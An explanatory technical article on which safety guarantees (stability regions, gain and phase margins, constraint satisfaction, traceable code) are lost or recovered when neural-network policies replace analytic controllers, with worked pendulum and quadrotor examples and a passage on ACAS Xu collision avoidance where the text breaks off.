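# What safety guarantees are lost when learned policies replace analytic controllers

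## What can be proved about an analytic controller

Control engineering is the design of devices that steer machines automatically. A thermostat, a car's cruise control and an aircraft's autopilot all repeatedly measure what a machine is doing, compare it with a target and compute a correction, often many times a second. Engineers call the machine the plant and the device that computes the corrections the controller. Each correction changes the plant, which affects the next measurement and therefore the next correction. This cycle is called feedback, and the plant and controller together are called the closed loop. Nearly everything worth proving is a property of the closed loop, because a controller is safe or unsafe only in combination with a plant.

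For most of the field's history, engineers have derived controllers from equations that describe the plant. Because an analytic controller and the plant model are both formulas, a mathematician can combine them and prove things about the result. The newer method is to train a neural network, on recorded data or by trial and error in simulation, to map measurements to good actions. Machine-learning researchers call this map a policy. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) treats "policy" and "controller" as synonyms, and credits learned policies with milestones in robotic grasping and drone control. But using a learned policy means losing guarantees. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem et al., 2025) observes that models trained purely on data are good at capturing patterns but often come with no assurance of safety, or even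 of consistency with physics.

The safety guarantees lost by switching to a learned policy depend on which ones the analytic controller had. "Safe" covers several properties, each with its own proof, and an inverted pendulum is simple enough to illustrate all of them.

### A pendulum on its end

Picture a rigid rod with a weight at the top, a hinge at the bottom, and a motor at the hinge that can twist the rod either way. Let θ be the angle from upright, θ' the speed at which that angle changes, and θ'' its acceleration. In units that make the mass, the length and the strength of gravity all equal to one (and with no friction), the model of the plant is

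θ'' = sin θ + u

The term sin θ is gravity, which pulls the rod away from upright, and u is the motor's torque. The pair (θ, θ') is the state, which is all one needs to know now to predict the effect of a given torque. Stein (2003), a control engineer, recalls that students in the 1950s and 1960s learned control on this problem because rockets have to balance on their exhaust plumes. An aircraft whose lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity obeys very similar equations.

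The controller in this example is

u = −3θ − 2θ'

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the rod towards upright, and the second like a damper that resists motion. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the closed loop becomes θ'' = −2θ − 2θ'. Its solutions are combinations of terms e^(st), where s² + 2s + 2 = 0, which gives s = −1 ± i. The real part, −1, means that a small lean shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time (roughly a third of a second for a rod one metre long). The imaginary part means that the rod sways a little as it returns to upright. With the motor off, the roots are +1 and −1, and the +1 root corresponds to a lean that grows until the rod falls.

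### Stability, and from where

The roots determine what happens for small angles, but not how small the angles must be. The full equation contains sin θ and has no simple solution to inspect. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a method that doesn't require solving the equation. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces it with a hanging pendulum that has some friction. The pendulum's total energy falls at the rate bθ'², where b is the friction coefficient, so it can never rise, and the pendulum can stay without losing energy only at its points of rest. This proves that the pendulum ends up at rest.

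A Lyapunov function generalises the energy. Write x for the whole state and put the target at x = 0. The function V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every other x

If such a V exists in some region around the target, the target is asymptotically stable: the closed loop stays close if it starts close enough, and it eventually arrives. (If V merely never rises, the loop stays close, and a further argument has to show that it arrives.) For the pendulum one can take

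V = 1.25θ² + 0.5θθ' + 0.375θ'²

Differentiating V and substituting θ'' = −2θ − 2θ' gives dV/dt = −(θ² + θ'²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The full equation adds the term (0.5θ + 0.75θ')(sin θ − θ), but a few lines of algebra show that this term never outweighs the rest, however large the angle. So V falls from every starting state. El Mabsout makes a similar claim about the inverted pendulum in general, that a suitable controller brings it upright from any starting angle.

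This is a correct theorem about a motor that does not exist. With the rod hanging straight down, the controller commands a torque of 3π, over nine times the largest torque that gravity can exert. Suppose instead that the motor can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. Gravity's torque at 30 degrees is sin 30° = 0.5. A pendulum at rest beyond that angle feels more torque from gravity than the motor can supply, so it accelerates away from upright and falls, and no choice of controller can prevent it. Stability now holds only from some starting states. They form the region of attraction:

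the set of all x(0) for which x(t) → 0 as t → ∞

To find part of this region, engineers use invariant sets, which are sets that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. Every Lyapunov function V supplies them. If V decreases everywhere in the bounded set where V ≤ ρ, for some number ρ, the state stays in that set and converges to the target. For the pendulum, a cautious choice of ρ includes only states where the controller never commands more than 0.5, since the earlier proof applies unchanged there. This gives ρ ≈ 0.0189, and the resulting set is an ellipse that includes a pendulum at rest only up to about 7 degrees.

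Seven degrees is a long way short of thirty, and the shortfall lies entirely in the proof. Take instead the function

E = ½θ'² + cos θ − 1 + ∫₀^θ sat(3s) ds

where sat cuts its argument off at ±0.5. This is kinetic energy plus gravitational energy plus the energy stored in the capped "spring". It never rises, because the damping term can only remove energy, and the potential part of it climbs all the way out to a rim at exactly 30 degrees. It follows that the same controller, with the same weak motor, recovers every pendulum that starts at rest inside 30 degrees. A small certified region can therefore reflect a poor choice of V more than a poor controller, which is worth remembering when someone compares two controllers by the size of their certified regions.

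In *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, Coskun and colleagues found the same pattern on a more realistic model with friction. They limited the motor to a half, a quarter and an eighth of gravity's maximum torque, tried three shapes of pendulum, and estimated each true region from 100,000 simulated starts. Quadratic functions like V gave safe but small regions, and adding an energy-like term enlarged them. Their procedure checks the condition on dV/dt at randomly sampled states and shrinks the region whenever a sample violates it. "Certified" seems too strong a word for this, since the states between samples go unchecked. This problem is harder to solve when the controller is a neural network.

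### Margins for error

Everything so far takes the equation θ'' = sin θ + u at face value. Suppose the motor is weaker or stronger than its data sheet claims and delivers k times the command. The small-angle equation then gives

s² + 2ks + (3k − 1) = 0

and both roots have negative real parts exactly when k is greater than one third. Below that, the spring is too weak to hold up the weight. Above it there is no upper limit. The loop can also absorb a delay between measurement and action, up to about 0.46 time units, or 0.15 seconds for the one-metre rod.

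These tolerances are stability margins. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The gain margin is how much the gain can change before the closed loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much the timing can shift, measured as an angle within one cycle of oscillation. Flight control typically requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, which allows the gain to double or halve, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The pendulum's phase margin is 53 degrees, which meets the phase requirement.

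Checking margins one design at a time is routine. The striking discovery was that a whole class of controllers has good margins automatically. A linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimises a running total of squared errors and squared effort for a linear plant,

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where the designer picks the weights Q and R. If the pendulum's designer charges 3θ² + 0.25θ'² + u², for instance, the optimal law is u = −3θ − 2.5θ', the controller above with slightly more damping, and the phase margin rises to 63 degrees. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that such regulators tolerate large errors in the plant even when it has several inputs. The gain in each input channel may halve or grow without limit, or its phase may shift by up to 60 degrees, and the loop remains stable. In their history of the subject, Safonov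 and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit the gain half of this to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace the underlying inequality back to Rudolf Kalman.

The guaranteed margins of an optimal regulator with one input follow from Kalman's inequality. Engineers plot the loop's response to oscillations of every frequency as a curve in the complex plane, and the loop is on the edge of instability when the curve touches the point −1. The inequality implies that the optimal regulator's curve stays at least one unit from that point. By Grauer's formulas, a loop whose curve keeps a distance d from −1 tolerates a gain between 1/(1 + d) and 1/(1 − d) times its nominal value, and a phase shift of up to 2 arcsin(d/2). Setting d = 1 gives a lower gain limit of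 one half, an infinite upper limit and a phase margin of 60 degrees. The curve for the hand-picked law −3θ − 2θ' comes within 0.89 of −1, so the law is not optimal for any such cost.

The guarantee holds only if the controller receives the entire state, and real machines rarely measure all of it. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates what the sensors miss by running a copy of the plant model alongside the plant and correcting it with each noisy measurement. A regulator that acts on these estimates is called LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, and it too is optimal in theory. By the mid-1970s, engineers already had practical reasons to doubt it. Safonov and Fan describe a classified design study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

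The theoretical answer came from Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, whose abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. The filter's copy of the plant includes an assumed motor gain. If the real gain is m times the assumed one, the filter goes on predicting with the wrong value, and stability requires

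1 + (1 − m)df > 0

where d grows with the noise that the designer assumes and f with the weight that the designer puts on errors. So m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With both settings at one, d and f are each about 4.24, and a motor 6 per cent stronger than expected is enough to destabilise the loop. With both at a thousand, a tenth of one per cent is enough. By raising the settings further, one can make the margin as small as one likes.

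Many LQG controllers have good margins, but Doyle showed that LQG design does not guarantee them, so designers have to compute the margins of each controller. This is a modest loss, because the controller and the filter are both linear and the computation is easy. Doyle also suggested that designers could recover some robustness by setting up the filter for more noise than is actually present. His result still shows that adding one component to a loop can remove a guarantee, even when each component is optimal by its own standard.

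### Limits that must hold at every moment

Stability concerns where the pendulum ends up. It does not rule out a wide swing on the way, and that swing often causes the damage. A robot arm must not hit a person on the way to its target, and a chemical reactor must not overheat, even for a minute, before it settles. Requirements like these are called constraints, and the controllers described so far cannot represent them. For example, the law −3θ − 2θ' will command a torque of 9 even if the motor can deliver only 0.5.

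Model-predictive control builds the constraints in. At each time step the controller solves an optimisation problem: it searches for a sequence of N future actions that has the lowest predicted cost and keeps every predicted state and action within the limits. For the pendulum the conditions might be

x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k), |u_k| ≤ 0.5, |θ_k| ≤ 20° for each step k, and x_N inside the ellipse V ≤ 0.0189

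where f is the model's prediction of the next state. The controller carries out only the first action, measures again and solves the whole problem afresh.

The proof depends mainly on the condition on the last state. Without it, the controller could follow a seemingly good plan into a state from which every continuation breaks a limit just beyond the horizon. With it, a valid plan at one time step guarantees a valid plan at the next. The new plan can be built from the old one by dropping the action already carried out and adding one step of u = −3θ − 2θ' at the end. Inside the ellipse, that law never requires an input larger than 0.5, never lets the angle exceed 8 degrees and never takes the state outside the ellipse (provided the time steps are short enough), so the extended plan obeys every limit. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one is always available. By induction, a pendulum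 that starts with a valid plan always stays within its limits.

The guarantee holds for ever only in the model. A gust that the model omits can push the real pendulum to a state where no valid plan exists, and then the optimiser returns nothing. Designers deal with this by tightening the limits inside the optimisation to leave room for disturbances up to a size they must choose. The tighter limits reduce performance.

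### Code that a person can follow

A proof about u = −3θ − 2θ' applies to the real system only if its software implements that formula. This is easy to check for an analytic controller. The software for this one consists of two multiplications and a subtraction, and a reviewer can trace each number to a design calculation and each line to a requirement. Certification authorities for aircraft software have built their procedures around that kind of tracing.

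Redundant hardware protects against component failures but not against design errors. Stein put the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment of his day at one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. He explained that designers build reliable systems from such parts by running 2f + 1 channels in parallel, so that the working channels can outvote f failed ones. But an undiscovered design error shared by every channel makes them all fail in the same way, so voting cannot detect it. For this reason the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, carried three backup channels with much simpler control laws in analogue electronics, and the Airbus A320 used software from separate teams on two brands of microprocessor.

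Traceable code completes a list of four guarantees, and for any controller, analytic or learned, one can ask about each of them separately:

- Stability: from which starting states does the closed loop return to its target, and what proves it?
- Margins: how much error in gain, and how much delay, can the loop absorb?
- Constraint satisfaction: do the limits hold at every moment, and against disturbances of what size?
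- Traceable code: can a reviewer follow the running software back to its requirements?

A controller can have some of these guarantees without the others. Doyle's regulators are stable but have almost no margin. The simple pendulum law has generous margins but does not account for the torque limit. A model-predictive controller stays within limits, but its software contains a numerical optimiser, which is much harder to review than the pendulum law's two multiplications.

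### Where the proofs stop

Each of these proofs covers a particular model, region and set of disturbances. Engineers can widen all three, but with trade-offs. Tedrake's example is the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + αx³. If α is exactly 1, every start with |x| < 1 returns to zero. If α is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, a single Lyapunov function can cover the whole range, but the guaranteed region shrinks to |x| < 0.82. If α is 1 but there is an unknown steady push of up to 0.25, the proof no longer guarantees convergence to zero. It guarantees only an invariant set, meaning that a state that starts within 0.82 of zero stays within that distance. This guarantee does not cover a push of 0.5.

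For aircraft, the model changes during flight. The margins of the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic demonstrator, come from linear approximations of a nonlinear simulation, and Grauer reports that engineers computed these at 1,303 combinations of speed, altitude, weight and configuration. This analysis is thorough, but each result covers only small motions around one flight condition.

Some plants make good margins unattainable, whoever designs the controller. Hendrik Bode's theorem shows that a linear feedback loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and that the total amplification is larger for an unstable plant. Stein applied the theorem to the X-29, whose pitch would diverge by a factor of e every sixth of a second without control. He found that the worst amplification had to be at least about 1.75, and that a loop close to that limit had a phase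 margin of 35 degrees, short of the required 45. Several design teams had argued for years about each other's mistakes. Using NASA's models of the aircraft, Grauer also got about 35 degrees at the most unstable conditions, although he disagrees with Stein about which hardware was responsible and considers the method too rough to replace detailed analysis. The X-29 flew on a special exemption from the margin requirement.

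The region in which a controller can stabilise a plant matters as much as its stability margin. Stein generalises the 30-degree argument to show that no controller can stabilise an unstable plant with limited actuators from every state. This is true whether the limit is on an actuator's speed or its force. On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter with three digital control channels and three analogue backups, crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. The official findings were not yet final when Stein discussed the case, but press reports suggested that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Saab redesigned the control laws. A gentler controller moves the surfaces less sharply and so stays below the rate limit for longer, but by Bode's theorem it also suppresses disturbances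 less.

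## Neural controllers for pendulums and quadrotors: proving stability after training

A neural network can reproduce the pendulum law u = −3θ − 2θ' exactly, and it needs only two neurons to do so. The most common kind of artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this operation ReLU. Any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so the network

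u = ReLU(−3θ − 2θ') − ReLU(3θ + 2θ')

is the old controller in a different notation, and every proof about the old controller still holds.

Stability becomes harder to prove when training changes the weights and adds neurons. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of angle and speed. One layer of 64 neurons can cut that plane into as many as 2,081 pieces, with a different linear law on each piece. An engineer could still compute the roots for every piece, but they would no longer determine whether the whole loop is stable, because a loop that switches between linear laws can be unstable even when each law is stable on its own. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) notes that the traditional stability conditions for linear systems do not directly apply to neural controllers. It adds that deciding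 stability is NP-hard in general even when the loop contains a single neuron, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Lyapunov's method still applies to a trained network. For the two-term formula, a few lines of algebra were enough to show that the Lyapunov function V falls from every state. A trained network's expression is too long to work through by hand, so a computer has to check that V falls.

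Testing a trained controller on a grid of states doesn't prove stability, because the states between the grid points remain unchecked. The test also becomes slow as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per axis, a pendulum, which has two state variables, needs 10^4 checks. A quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) needs 10^12 even in the simplified planar version, which moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables: two position coordinates, the tilt, and the rate of change of each. At a million checks per second, this takes nearly twelve days.

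Before neural networks, engineers designed Lyapunov functions by hand or computed them automatically. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes hand design as a matter of intuition and luck. The main automated method writes the required inequalities as sums of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative, and uses an optimiser to find the coefficients. It works only for plants with polynomial equations and scales poorly to many states. Detailleur and colleagues extend it to neural controllers using the fact that y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, all polynomial conditions. The plant must still be polynomial, so the pendulum's sin θ would first need an approximation.

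### Training the controller and its proof together

The approach that has gone furthest makes V a neural network too and trains it alongside the controller. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose the shape of V so that part of the proof comes free:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁

Here φ is the network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights. The controller also clips its output at the motor's limits, so the torque limit, which was missing from the pendulum formula, holds by construction.

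That leaves the decrease condition. Time runs in steps here, so write x⁺ for the state one step after x, and let B be a box of states around the target. The condition is

for every x in B with V(x) < ρ: V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ is also in B

with κ a small positive constant. If it holds, the states in B with V below ρ form an invariant set and a certified part of the region of attraction.

A computer looks for such a pair of networks in a loop:

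1. A learning program proposes a controller and a function V. It usually starts from an analytic controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, first train the network to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, because joint training from random weights often fails to converge.
2. A search program starts from random states in B and moves each one uphill on the violation, towards states where V fails to fall. Any state that breaks the condition is a counterexample.
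3. The learning program adds the counterexamples to its training data and adjusts both networks until V falls at those states as well.
4. Once the search finds nothing, a verifier tries to prove the condition for the whole box. If it fails, training resumes, with the verifier's own counterexamples if it produced any.

Only the final verification step proves stability. The uphill search is fast because it isn't exhaustive, so it can find no counterexamples even when some exist. Earlier versions of the loop ran the slow verifier in every round. Yang and colleagues found that the uphill search guides training well enough that the verifier only needs to run afterward.

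They also removed a requirement that had made the problem needlessly hard. Earlier work required V to fall everywhere in the box B, but certified only the largest set of the form V < c that fits strictly inside it. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, V is the squared distance from the target, and B is a square. Every state in the square converges, but the old method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills 8 per cent of its box. The condition above certifies the whole box. The change was decisive for the planar quadrotor, because under the old requirement the search always found counterexamples and no controller passed.

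While checking older results, Yang and colleagues found that the verification code behind a 2023 paper had skipped parts of the box for a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft. With the error corrected, the 2023 training method no longer produced a controller that passed. A formal certificate can therefore be wrong if the program that issues it has a bug. One remedy is to recheck the proof with software built for that purpose. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models propose Lyapunov functions and checks them with the proof assistant Lean and automatic solvers.

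### Covering boxes instead of points

To prove something about every state in a box, a verifier computes a bound that holds across the whole box. Take a network with one input and three neurons:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The graph of h is a tent with a peak of 1 at x = 0. Suppose we want to prove that h stays below 1.5 for all x between −2 and 2. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. The first is at most 3, the second at least 0 and the third at most 1, so h is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the three extremes never occur at the same x.

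Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on x. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it, or below it if the neuron enters the sum with a minus sign. On this interval, the lines are 3(x + 2)/4 above the first neuron, x/2 below the second and (x + 2)/4 above the third. The x terms cancel in the sum 3(x + 2)/4 − x + (x + 2)/4, leaving a bound of 2, which is better but still above 1.5.

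Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the interval at zero and bounding each half separately. On the right half, two of the neurons are always on and need no approximation, and the bound becomes 1 − x/2, which is at most 1. On the left half, two neurons are always off and the bound is (x + 2)/2, which is also at most 1, so the claim holds at every point in the interval.

The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for the whole closed loop. It propagates linear bounds through the controller, the plant's equations and V. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box along one state coordinate and tries again. The bounds need to be tightest near the target, where V and its decrease both shrink to zero, so Yang and colleagues modified the verifier to split more often there.

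Verification takes so much computation mainly because its bounds are loose, and ordinary training does nothing to tighten them. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes, which are regions of the state space, as well as on individual points. The loss function includes the verifier's bound on the violation in each box, so training favours networks that are easy to verify. Only the boxes that fail are split. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 at the start of training to 29 million by the end, of which 95.6 per cent already passed. The verifier α,β-CROWN then starts from these boxes.

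### The quadrotor numbers

Shi and colleagues compared their method with that of Yang and colleagues on two versions of the planar quadrotor, one where the controller receives the true state and one where it has to estimate the state from sensors.

| Planar quadrotor | Method of 2024 | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| True state: verification time | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds |
| True state: volume of certified region | 3.29 | 54.39 |
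| Estimated state: verification time | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Estimated state: volume of certified region | 0.0000000067 | 0.0000011 |

The speedup is real, but the 49-second figure somewhat overstates it because it depends on boxes left over from training. Without those boxes, verification takes 144 seconds, and in the estimated case it had not finished after 12 hours. Training takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so part of the work has moved from verification to training.

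Comparing the volumes 54.39 and 0.0000011 is meaningless, because they multiply metres by radians by speeds, and the estimated case has eight dimensions (four for the state and four for the error in the estimate) instead of six. A better comparison is the share of the search box that each region fills. The newer method certifies about 1 per cent of its box with the true state and about 0.1 per cent with the estimated state. These shares make the regions seem narrower than they are. A smaller box with 1 per cent of the volume in six dimensions is still 46 per cent as wide along every axis, and one with 0.1 per cent in eight dimensions is 43 per cent as wide.

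Most of the shrinkage is in the search boxes. The box for the true state allows position errors of 75 centimetres, any tilt, and speeds of 4 metres per second. The box for the estimated state allows a height error of 10 centimetres and a tilt of 36 degrees, and the initial estimate of height must be right to within 5 centimetres. So the certificate with sensors covers only a drone that starts close to its target with a nearly correct estimate of its height. For comparison, the certified region of the pendulum with a strong motor and a known state fills 88 per cent of its box, and the proof takes 1.8 seconds.

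Yang and colleagues also report that their neural controller has a larger certified region for the quadrotor than a linear-quadratic regulator. This compares the methods of proof as well as the controllers, because they certified the regulator with the standard quadratic function and the neural controller with a function trained for the purpose. The pendulum example showed how much a poor choice of V can understate the region a controller stabilizes.

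### One region at a time

Bounding the controller, the plant and V together becomes loose quickly. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, published in November 2026, avoid some of this by exploiting the pieces into which a ReLU network divides its input. Within one piece, V is a linear function, so its gradient ∇V is a constant vector. In continuous time the decrease condition is then

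∇V · f(x) < 0

where f gives the rate of change of the state, including the controller's effect. The only curved part left is f. Checking that V is positive is easier still, because a linear function takes its minimum over a piece at a corner, so it is enough to evaluate V at the corners.

The program finds the pieces by starting in one, crossing each of its walls into the neighbouring pieces, and repeating this until none is left. Many processors can do this in parallel, since each layer of the network subdivides the previous layer's pieces independently. In one illustration, a candidate V with eight neurons splits a square into 16 pieces, and the check finds violations in ten of them. All ten counterexamples go back into training, whereas a verifier that stops at its first counterexample would return only one.

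Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the condition refutes the function, and such a state is quick to check once found. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can confirm every valid function in polynomial time. The proof encodes a known hard problem, maximising a quadratic function over a polytope, in the plant's equations. The check is therefore hard even for quadratic plants, and although a better verifier can handle larger problems, the worst case remains hard. Checking positivity is easy given a list of the corners of all the function's linear pieces, but finding those pieces is hard.

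Hyperlyve listed the pieces of a 300-neuron aircraft collision avoidance network more than 150 times faster than the slower of two rival tools, which is its headline speedup. It was about 44 times faster than the other tool, and on three of the eight test networks a rival was slightly faster. Its verification results are more impressive. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds on CPUs to verify a valid Lyapunov function for a two-link robot arm with a neural controller, while α,β-CROWN had not finished after an hour with a GPU.

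The arm is also the largest system with a neural controller that Hyperlyve certified. It has four states, and its joints start within 22.5 degrees of the target. Finding and verifying V took 3,194 seconds. The largest system overall was a ten-state model of an epidemic spreading through a network, which has no controller and took 77 seconds. Hyperlyve does not yet train controllers, and it was not tested on the quadrotor.

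These proofs also exclude a small region around the target. The decrease is exactly zero at the target, and rounding in computer arithmetic makes it impossible to confirm a strict inequality arbitrarily close by. Hyperlyve excludes states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate, and the tools it was compared with exclude between about 10⁻⁴ and 0.1. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who also exclude a neighbourhood, acknowledge that such a proof shows that the state gets close to the target but does not establish asymptotic stability. This hardly matters in practice when the excluded distance is 10⁻⁶, but it might at 0.1.

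### How many states?

Other recent work handles systems with more states, either by proving a different property or by restricting the kind of system being controlled. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) covers a ten-state quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. It trains a controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which neighbouring trajectories always approach each other. This proves that the drone can follow a moving path, which is arguably more useful than proving that it can hover. Training takes under ten minutes. Checking a region requires evaluating 2^n corners for n states, which is 1,024 for ten states but over a million for twenty.

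*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) handles systems with up to 13,659 states, the largest being a power grid model that takes about 13 minutes. It certifies that the system never enters a forbidden set, but does not certify stability. It also requires the plant to be monotone, meaning that if one trajectory starts at least as high as another in every coordinate, it stays that way. The balanced pendulum is not monotone, because a rod that starts leaning to the right sways past upright to the left, while a rod that starts upright stays there, so their order reverses.

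*SCORE* (2026) reaches 500 states by giving up certainty and estimating statistically whether a violation exists. On the same test system, methods that combine neural networks with general-purpose logical solvers failed beyond two states, and sum-of-squares methods failed at 20. But the test system was linear, so a standard matrix equation gives an exact Lyapunov function for it. The result shows that the sampling scales, but it is weaker evidence that the sampling would find rare violations in a nonlinear plant.

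Unless the plant has some special structure, formal stability proofs for neural controllers are therefore limited to systems with roughly ten states or fewer, while a walking robot has dozens.

### When the model comes from data

Every certificate so far assumes that somebody knows the plant's equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, published in August 2026, weaken this assumption. They write the plant as

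dx/dt = A·Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of terms that might appear, such as θ', sin θ and u, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. With clean measurements and enough variety in them, linear algebra recovers A exactly. The familiar loop then trains the controller and V on the recovered model. In one simulated example, 50 samples were enough to design a controller that holds an iron ball under an electromagnet with an air gap of 7 millimetres, with deviations of up to 1.5 millimetres inside the box that the verifier checked.

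If the measurements are noisy, many matrices A fit the data, and V has to fall for all of them. Hu and colleagues guarantee this with the condition

2∇V·f̂ + α‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + (1/α)‖Z₀⁺Z‖² < 0

Here f̂ is the closed loop under the estimated model, Δ bounds the total noise, Z₀⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table of recorded terms, and α is a positive number chosen during training. The second term grows with the noise, and the third is large where the data contain little information about the plant. So the estimated model must be stable by a large enough margin to outweigh both terms. They certified a simulated pendulum this way from 50 noisy samples.

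Hu and colleagues also use the classical method to prove stability in the hole around the target. Close enough to the target, the smooth closed loop is nearly linear, so its roots determine whether it is stable. Calculating how close is close enough requires a bound on how sharply the closed loop curves inside the hole. They estimate that bound by sampling states and taking the largest value, so they could again miss a larger value between the sampled points, though the region is very small. For the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, the linear argument covers a radius eight times larger than needed, which leaves ample room for error in the estimate. For the iron ball the factor is only about 1.5, so the proof would fail if the true curvature were 55 per cent above the largest sampled value.

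The stronger assumption is that the list Z contains the plant's true terms. If friction in the real plant follows a law missing from the list, the certificate does not cover that plant. All three examples are simulations with two or three states, so the true terms were known to be on the list.

Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which verifiers try to prove stability for a planar quadrotor whose equations have been replaced by a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines, but a successful proof applies only to the network's approximation of the equations, which are themselves an approximation of a real quadrotor.

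### What the certificates leave out

The best of these methods restore the first guarantee listed for analytic controllers, stability from a stated set of starting states. They also account for motor limits and provide an invariant set, which can keep the state within bounds. For a plant with few states and a trustworthy model, the result is a proof rather than statistical evidence.

The quadrotor certificates mostly lack stability margins. They hold for one motor strength and no delay, whereas the pendulum formula tolerates a wide range of motor strengths and a short delay. V has to fall by a fixed fraction at each step, so there must be some slack for errors in the model, but the headline results do not express it as a gain or phase margin. A verifier could in principle treat the motor's gain as one more coordinate of the box and require V to fall for every gain between a half and two,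 which would make a six-dimensional problem seven-dimensional. Allowing for delay would take more computation, because the state would have to include past commands. An engineer can also linearise a smooth network at the target and compute ordinary margins there, but these apply only to small motions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) moves towards certified margins by looking for functions that keep falling under disturbances up to a stated size.

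The lack of margins is most worrying when the state has to be estimated. The estimator that Yang and colleagues certify predicts the next state with an exact copy of the plant's equations and corrects it with a neural network. Doyle's counterexample has the same structure, and a motor slightly stronger than modelled destabilised its loop. Doyle's result doesn't show that the neural version is equally fragile, but the certificate can't rule it out, because it allows for uncertainty only in the starting state and the starting estimate.

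Controllers that use cameras can't yet be verified, for a related reason. Verifying a loop that includes a sensor requires a formula for the sensor's reading in every state. The certified quadrotor measures its distance to flat ground along six laser beams, so the formula is simple trigonometry. Nobody has a comparable formula for a camera's image of a forest at dusk, and Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

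Finally, a certificate covers only one set of weights. If an engineer raises the pendulum's damping gain from 2 to 2.5, the loop will obviously be better damped, and one line of algebra gives the new roots. Retraining a network shifts all its weights, and Shi and colleagues observe that further training can create counterexamples in boxes that had already passed. The whole proof has to be run again, and it may fail. Repeating a proof that takes 49 seconds, or even 0.8 hours, is practical for a controller that engineers retrain in the laboratory and then freeze, but a controller that keeps learning while it flies would invalidate its certificate with every update.

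## Aircraft collision avoidance: a lookup table compressed into neural networks

A collision avoidance system has to keep two aircraft apart while controlling only one of them, whereas the pendulum and quadrotor controllers each steer one machine towards a fixed target. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which the ACAS X family of systems is designed to replace. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories every second: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Engineers flight-tested ACAS Xu on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014.

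### A policy stored as a table

Nobody derived a formula for when to turn. The designers instead described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state s' after an advisory a in state s, along with a reward for each step. Near-collisions carry a large penalty and unnecessary alerts a small one. Dynamic programming then computes a score for every state and advisory:

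Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · max Q(s', a')

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected score of the next state, assuming the best advisory a' from then on. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

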